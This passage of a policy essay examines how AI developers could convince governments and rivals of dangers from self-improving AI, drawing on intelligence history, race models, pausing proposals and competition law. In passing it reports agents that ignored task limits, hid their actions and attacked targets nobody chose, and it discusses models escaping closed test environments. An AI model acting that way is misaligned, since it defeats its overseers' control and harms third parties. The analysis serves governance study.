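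Cyber attacks had made ministers more receptive. Burnham said that a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions appeared to have used AI tools, and that there had been more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The attacks are good evidence that criminals can use AI but much weaker evidence that AI will soon improve itself beyond human control, although a minister dealing with such attacks may find that loss of control easier to imagine.

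### How states have made secret evidence believable

Governments often ask other people to trust evidence that they can't fully reveal. Three cases from military intelligence had very different results.

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. Adlai Stevenson, the US ambassador to the United Nations, showed the pictures to the Security Council on 25 October. His credibility had suffered the year before, when he showed the UN a photograph of a bomber supposedly flown by Cuban defectors, without knowing that the plane was part of a CIA operation. The Soviet ambassador, Valerian Zorin, reminded him of the incident.

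But the new photographs showed particular objects at particular places, and Stevenson offered to direct a UN team to the sites if Cuba would admit one. The Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles three days later, and the United States used ships and aircraft to monitor their departure. American analysts hadn't found the nuclear warheads already on the island, so the public evidence understated the danger.

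Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, had a much better personal reputation when he addressed the Security Council on 5 February 2003. He argued that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction and presented satellite images, intercepted conversations and drawings of mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The drawings looked specific, but nobody had photographed a laboratory. They were based largely on the account of an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball, whom German intelligence was handling and the CIA had not been able to question. Curveball later admitted that he had made it up.

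UN inspectors already in Iraq could check some of Powell's claims. On 7 March the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported finding no evidence that the aluminium tubes Powell had linked to a nuclear weapons programme were for anything except rockets. The United States and its allies invaded 13 days later and never found the stockpiles. An outside check is useful only if the people making the decision will change course when a claim fails it.

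When the United States and Britain warned in late 2021 that Russia might invade Ukraine, the mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons were still damaging American credibility. The two governments released an unusual amount of intelligence, including estimates of troop numbers and descriptions of planned pretexts for war. Anyone could check the military build-up in commercial satellite photographs, but the photographs could not show whether Vladimir Putin intended to invade. French analysts saw the same build-up and thought Russia had too much to lose by invading. When a reporter asked for proof that Russia was planning a staged video, a State Department spokesman could offer only the government's word.

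Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, brought up the earlier intelligence failures himself at the UN on 17 February 2022, and said he had come to prevent a war, not to start one. He said he would be relieved if Russia changed course and proved the prediction wrong. Because the warning was meant to prevent an invasion, the absence of one would not have shown whether the warning had been false or had worked. Russia invaded a week later, which confirmed the main warning and made allies more willing to believe the next one. But many American officials had also expected Kyiv to fall within days, so being right about the invasion didn't make them reliable about how it would go.

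Outsiders can often check a developer's evidence of a dangerous capability, as they can photographs of troops or missiles. Its forecast that AI will escape control is more like a judgement about Putin's intentions. People can accept the evidence and still reasonably doubt the forecast, so a developer that presents both as equally certain risks repeating Powell's mistake. A good reputation also can't make up for an unreliable source like Curveball.

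A government can also bring in companies that have their own evidence and would pay for part of the response. Late in 2026, three US cybersecurity agencies issued a statement on recent advances in cryptography. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. thezvi thought the situation was still unclear, but the companies were recommending expensive work that they would have to do themselves, so they were less likely to be raising a false alarm for commercial advantage.

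### The risks of telling a government

A government might not keep the evidence secret. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models and cyber threats would become a target for attackers. The Constitution also protects what members of Congress say in debate. Senator Mike Gravel used this protection in 1971 to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, during a subcommittee hearing. Letting cleared officials read the evidence only on the developer's premises would reduce the risk.

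Officials might also want the technology for themselves. A developer that proves its model can break into well-defended networks also shows that it would be useful to a spy agency. Three days after signing the June order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. During the earlier dispute over military use of Claude, the Defense Department had threatened to make Anthropic cooperate by using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, told The Register that even the order's provision for choosing trusted partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration.

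The most serious risk is that a government believes the warning and responds by speeding up AI development. In August 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt, in a letter drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and hinted that Germany was already working on them. The letter helped start the research that led to the Manhattan Project. Germany's programme turned out to be far behind, and by 1945 Szilard was petitioning against dropping the bomb on Japan. Officials who hear that AI may soon improve itself could likewise conclude that the United States has to develop such AI before China does.

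A developer can't remove this risk, but it can choose what to emphasise. Evidence that a model is extremely good at hacking makes it attractive to a military that can keep it under control. The model becomes much less attractive if the evidence shows that it ignores limits on its task, hides what it is doing or attacks targets nobody chose, because those failures would endanger any government that used it. OpenAI's agents did some of these things at Hugging Face, and the records of that behaviour may be more useful in persuading officials to slow down than another demonstration of the models' abilities.

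## Persuading competitors without helping them race

Officials who learn what a model can do may want one of their own. Rival developers already want one, and they have the chips and researchers to act quickly. A developer that wants its competitors to slow down has to convince them that the danger is real without showing them how to go faster.

### The rival's decision

Consider a rival that would gain $10 billion by carrying on if the danger is unreal, and lose $100 billion by carrying on if it is real. If the rival puts the probability of danger at *p*, carrying on brings an average gain of 10 × (1 − *p*) and an average loss of 100 × *p*. The loss is larger once *p* is above 10/110, or about 9%. More generally, if carrying on gains G when the danger is unreal and costs L when it is real, the rival should stop when:

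probability of danger > G / (G + L)

The 9% threshold is low. The official in the worked example started at 10%, so a rival with the same view should stop even without a warning.

But this calculation assumes that the harm would all be prevented if the rival stopped, and much of it may happen anyway if other developers carry on. If stopping prevents only a fifth of the harm, it saves $20 billion when the danger is real, and the bar rises to 10/30, or about 33%. In the worked example, a bare warning raised belief to only 17%, while independent confirmation raised it to 62%, which is enough. If stopping prevented only a fiftieth of the harm, the bar would be 83%, and even the confirmed warning would not be enough.

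Convincing a rival of the danger and coordinating a stop are therefore separate problems. Better evidence makes a rival more confident that the danger is real, while an agreement that everyone will stop reduces how confident it must be before it stops. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts how two chief executives described the coordination problem at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

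A company also counts mainly its own losses. If only $10 billion of the $100 billion loss would fall on the rival, its bar is 50% even when everyone else has agreed to stop. Laws that made developers pay for more of the harm they cause would lower that bar.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes races in which the players carry on however large the shared catastrophe would be, contrary to the common intuition that a big enough disaster must deter everyone. The rule above gives the same answer in an extreme case. If a rival expects that its own stopping would not reduce the harm, the size of the harm doesn't affect its decision, and no evidence of danger can change its mind.

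### How evidence can backfire

Evidence of danger is often also evidence of success. A competitor that reads METR's assessment of Anthropic learns that AI has probably helped to double the company's pace of progress. It may conclude that both the danger and the potential rewards are greater than it thought, and that it is falling behind.

These conclusions can cancel out. Suppose the evidence raises the rival's belief in the danger from 17% to 62%, but also convinces it that carrying on would be worth $40 billion if the danger is unreal. If stopping would still remove $20 billion of harm if the danger is real, the belief needed to justify stopping rises from 33% to 67%. The rival's belief is still below that level, so it carries on.

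A developer that describes its model as frighteningly capable could provoke competitors to speed up, even if it is trying to restrain them. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping that the United States would believe it was far behind and give up. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that the Americans built missiles faster instead. By the time the Americans learned in 1961 that they had been misled, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The United States had more than 1,000 by 1965.

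### What models of races say about secrecy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known formal treatment of the problem. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly. If it doesn't, there is a disaster, which every team values at 0.

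A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity". An enmity of 1 means the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster, while 0 means it doesn't care who wins. If the maximum capability is high, differences in skill mostly decide the race, and cutting corners on safety gains a team relatively little.

Armstrong and his co-authors compared three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

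| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to win, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. But developers constantly test their own models, so they can't return to ignorance. Their practical choice is between the last two columns. Openness is worse in the first row, where the teams are bitter enemies, and better in the second, where they are less hostile and capability matters less.

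Emery-Xu and colleagues made the model more realistic by adding luck. The highest score always wins in the original, but in their version, which has two competing states, a higher score only improves the odds, by an amount that depends on a number called decisiveness. A state that is half a point ahead wins 62% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and more than 99% of the time when it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then improves a state's odds a lot.

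Luck also changes the case for openness. When states can see each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close cut safety to win. In the new model, openness is safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive. In one example, with enmity close to its maximum, openness became more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness was above about 6.

Their historical cases fit this pattern. The United States and the Soviet Union were close in rocketry in 1957, and the public launch of Sputnik led the Americans to hurry their own satellite into orbit four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and didn't set off a race with its rivals. But Emery-Xu and his co-authors chose the cases to illustrate the model, so the cases are not a test of it.

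The leading AI developers are close together. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Claude Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated attack. So far no developer has been forced out by a rival's small lead, which suggests that small leads matter fairly little. That could change quickly if the leader can use its AI to build the next one. Rivals who hear a warning about self-improving AI therefore learn that small leads may soon matter much more, and revealing a close race does the most harm when they do.

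### Seeing a rival stop

In those models, each competitor chooses its level of safety once, but real developers can watch each other and respond. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, studied this in two 2026 papers. In the first, *Racing to Ruin*, two firms keep advancing their technology until they choose to stop for good. The chance of a disaster depends on how far the leading firm has advanced, and a disaster ends both firms' profits.

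Suppose another month of work would raise a firm's profits by 2% and carry a 3% chance of disaster. The firm would rather stop, as long as its rival does too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm can immediately see when the other stops, neither will continue past the point where the risk outweighs the gain. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice, do the same calculation and stop as well.

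This can fail if firms find out about each other's decisions too slowly, and both may then race until the disaster happens. They also race to disaster if they have too little trust that their rival is the kind of company that would ever stop. Faster detection isn't always an improvement, because a firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can prevent an early stop that would otherwise have happened, until further improvements make it possible again.

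In the second paper, firms can slow down and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds a safety threshold that advances at a steady rate as research and institutions improve. A disaster can happen only when the leading firm is ahead of the threshold. The paper compares racing at full speed with keeping pace with the threshold. Pacing can't last when the risk is low, and racing can't last when it is high. At intermediate risk, either can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. In one such case, if the leader slows down and its rival never does, the leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing. Even this small loss is enough to make a profit-maximising firm race.

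When safety progresses faster, firms give up less growth by keeping pace with it, which also makes pacing easier to sustain. A developer may therefore slow the race more by sharing a good safety technique with its rivals than by sharing another alarming result.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where a firm's newest models stay hidden until release. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if the delay before release is short enough, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival finds out. Anthropic recently had three unreleased models that considerably changed METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress, so this delay matters in practice.

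Ignorance is safest in the earlier models because competitors there cannot reward or punish restraint, so learning that a rival is close only makes them more reckless. When competitors can respond, information about a rival's progress also lets them see whether it is keeping to a slowdown. Openness is therefore more useful to rivals after they have agreed to slow down than before.

Both papers assume that the two firms know how dangerous each level of technology is. A developer first has to convince its rivals of that danger, so the papers describe the coordination problem that remains afterwards.

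### Four ways to share the evidence

A developer can choose how much a rival learns.

| What the developer shares | What the rival can check | What could help the rival race |
|---|---|---|
| A bare warning | Almost nothing | The news that something is possible |
| Its full data | Nearly everything | Its methods, and how far ahead it is |
| Its evidence, with an evaluator both companies use | Whether someone who knows both companies believes the warning | Little, if the evaluator keeps secrets |
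| A test that the rival runs on its own model | How its own model behaves | Which ability to look for, and a way to measure it |

Letting the audience repeat the test on its own model suits rivals particularly well, because few other audiences have a frontier model. If a developer finds that its model can escape from a closed environment, it can send competitors the environment, the instructions and the scoring program without saying how it trained the model. The rival's staff can then change the set-up, look for mistakes and see whether their own model escapes.

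Suppose a rival has heard a warning without evidence and puts the probability of danger at 17%. It then runs a test that it expects to give a bad result 70% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. A bad result would raise its estimate to about 59%, and a good one would lower it to about 6%. But if the test is faulty and harmless models fail it half the time, a bad result should raise the estimate to only about 22%. The rival should therefore try the test on an older model that everyone considers safe before relying on it.

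A good result may also mean only that the rival's model is weaker, which could encourage the rival to catch up. If the test is scored automatically, the rival could use it to train its model in the dangerous skill. When this is a serious risk, a shared evaluator could run the test and report only the result. METR would be an obvious candidate because it already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

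The same approach could work for evidence about the speed of AI research. Anthropic doesn't want rivals to read the redacted parts of METR's report, but OpenAI could apply METR's published methods to its own unreleased models. If OpenAI found a similar acceleration, it would have a reason to believe the warning without seeing Anthropic's secrets.

### What developers have shared so far

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. They published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with misuse, but that its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models. OpenAI found that Claude models often refused to answer factual questions when they were unsure, in up to 70% of cases on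 one set of tests, which avoided errors but made the models less useful.

Anthropic's praise for o3 is especially credible, because a company has little reason to flatter a competitor's product. The exercise also showed that rivals can test each other's models without handing over weights or training methods. But both companies tested models that anyone could already use, so neither had to reveal private evidence. A warning about an unreleased model would require much more trust.

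A more regular channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that all six had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. The agreement gives members a private way to warn each other, but it doesn't oblige a company that is warned to slow down, and outsiders can't see how much the members share.

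AI companies have a mixed record of keeping promises to share information about danger. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary commitments to the White House, including a commitment to share information about dangerous capabilities. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that the companies had shared such information by the end of 2024. All 16 belonged to a forum for sharing information, but only seven could point to a forum that shared information about risks. Nine had shared information with other companies, and only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, had shared information with the government.

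These figures could be too low, because a company that shared something in confidence without saying so publicly would have scored zero. They also predate the Forum's agreement. But they show that joining a forum is easy, and that membership alone is weak evidence that a company will pass on bad news. The average score across all the commitments was 53%.

The developers' safety frameworks also give them room to ignore a warning. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. Several measured risk relative to competitors, so if every leading developer learns that its model can attack company networks,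 each can dismiss the warning by saying that its own model adds little to the danger from the others.

### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a way to turn one developer's discovery into a pause by all of them. *Coordinated Pausing*, from 2023, has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
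2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, and stops publishing related research.
3. The developer or a third party tells other developers, who do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume work once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme.

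| Version | Who makes developers comply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The public and whistleblowers | A developer can simply carry on |
| A pausing agreement | Other developers, through penalties in a contract | A developer can pay the penalty and carry on |
| A mutual auditor | One auditor that tests every participant's models and decides when to resume | Developers may not trust one organisation with so much power |
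| A legal requirement | A regulator with powers to investigate and fine | Legislation is slow, and companies may lobby to weaken it |

They thought the mutual auditor offered the best balance between what would help and what developers might accept, though they wanted a legal requirement eventually. A respected auditor makes the danger more believable to a rival, and the promise that others will stop too means the rival needs less evidence before it stops.

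The pauses of 2026 were closest to the voluntary version and had predictable limits. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped different things at different times, and each decided for itself when to restart.

A market leader could trigger a pause dishonestly to hold competitors back, and a company that is behind could do the same to catch up. Alaga and Schuett suggest making tests transparent and protecting whistleblowers, since the deception would probably need help from several teams. An auditor that ran the tests itself would be a stronger safeguard.

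False alarms are another problem, because each one would make developers less willing to stop the next time. Alaga and Schuett would set the danger threshold very high, but they don't specify where it should be or how similar two models have to be before both must stop. These gaps are serious because a developer that stands to lose billions of dollars will argue that its model is different.

Developers could also keep improving their methods on small models during a pause, or train their models to pass the tests without making them safer. And a pause in the United States might help China. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought this last worry was overstated, because the pauses would be short, export controls limited China's access to chips, and Chinese companies had weaker incentives to build frontier models. The third reason is weaker now that Chinese companies release powerful open models. The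 first still holds for a pause of a few weeks, but not for the longer slowdown that some people want.

### The problem of competition law

An agreement between competitors to produce less is normally a cartel. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and judges condemn the most obvious agreements to limit output without asking whether they did any good. Companies can face criminal fines, and customers can sue for three times their losses. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has a similar ban, with an exception for agreements whose benefits meet strict conditions.

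Safety is a weak defence in American antitrust cases. In 1978 a professional society of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court ruled that competitors can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition is harmful. The European Commission has applied competition law to research as well as prices. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. An AI slowdown would have a much better purpose, but it too would be an agreement among rivals to limit technical development.

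Developers can still act without such an agreement. Each can decide on its own to pause, even if it hopes others will follow. They can jointly ask a government to impose a slowdown, because American law generally protects joint petitions even when the petitioners would profit. The petition "Pacing the Frontier" asked only for support in developing the tools for a slowdown. Developers can also warn each other about a specific danger, as long as they don't discuss prices, launch dates or whether to stop.

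*Coordinated Pausing* suggests that a mutual auditor could pass on warnings so that developers don't have to talk to each other. This would reduce the antitrust risk but might not remove it. In 2015 an appeals court upheld a finding that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among book publishers through a set of similar contracts. A court could likewise treat several developers' contracts with one auditor as an agreement among the developers.

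Public offers to rivals can also create antitrust risk. In 2006 the FTC brought a case against Valassis, which printed newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had used an earnings call to explain the terms on which it would stop a price war. Valassis settled. A developer that announces it will pause if two named rivals do the same has a better motive, but its lawyers would probably see a similar risk.

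By late 2026 neither Congress nor the American competition authorities appeared to have exempted a joint slowdown from antitrust law. The authorities had withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, which left companies with less guidance on what the law allows. Informal support from the White House wouldn't protect them either. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defense that officials had known about their price-fixing and let it happen.

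Two existing procedures might help. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, though its answer doesn't stop customers from suing. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against competition-law claims. Officials used Section 708 to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Nobody seems to have established whether Section 708 could cover an agreement to produce less of something.

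Both procedures need a willing government, as Amodei acknowledged in his essay when he said that parts of his plan were legally difficult. An exemption would also need narrow limits to answer the charge of regulatory capture. It would be harder to abuse if it covered only specified training runs, expired after a few months and banned any discussion of prices or customers.

### Rivals in China

American law can't compel a Chinese developer to stop, and a Chinese official has little reason to trust an American evaluator. But on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to Axios and Reuters, the next exchange was due by November.

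Neither the channel nor the dialogue is an agreement to slow down. The day after the announcement, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI. A Chinese developer that heard an American warning that week could fully believe it and still expect its American rivals to carry on. By the rule above, it would need to be much surer of the danger before it stopped.

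An incident channel could still help each side persuade the other. Each side can report an event that has already happened, such as agents escaping from a test, and the other can check whether its own systems have the same weakness. American officials could also send a Chinese institute a test to run on a Chinese model. The institute wouldn't have to trust American data or admit what it found. The risks are the same as between companies, except that a military might keep the test and train on it.

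An American warning can also sound like a threat. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power. If Anthropic reports that AI is helping to build its own successors, officials in Beijing may conclude that the United States is about to gain an overwhelming advantage. They might respond by speeding up their own work or, in the extreme case, by attacking before the United States gains that advantage.

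The United States could try to reassure Chinese leaders that it wouldn't use an advantage from AI to threaten China's survival. A public promise would be weak, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. The paper's other suggestions include building respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how models behave. The paper concedes that the United States would struggle to make its restraint credible if everyone were certain that it was about to acquire overwhelming power alone.

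But Chinese officials can't be certain of that. They may doubt that AI can provide such an advantage, that the United States will get it first, or that it would last. Patell and Guest argue that reassurance then only has to make an attack look worse than waiting, which is much easier than removing all suspicion. The same uncertainty makes it risky for a developer to exaggerate how close it is to a decisive breakthrough.

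A country that is behind may also hold back for its own reasons. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of competition between states, finds that the country behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile or the country behind isn't very capable. China may be too capable and too suspicious for this to be very reassuring.

The leader could offer something in return instead. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Similarly, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology. AI is harder to divide up, because a model that can design drugs well may also design weapons well, and better chips help with both. The exchange would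 also reverse current policy, since the United States limits China's access to advanced chips, and Amodei has called for tighter limits.
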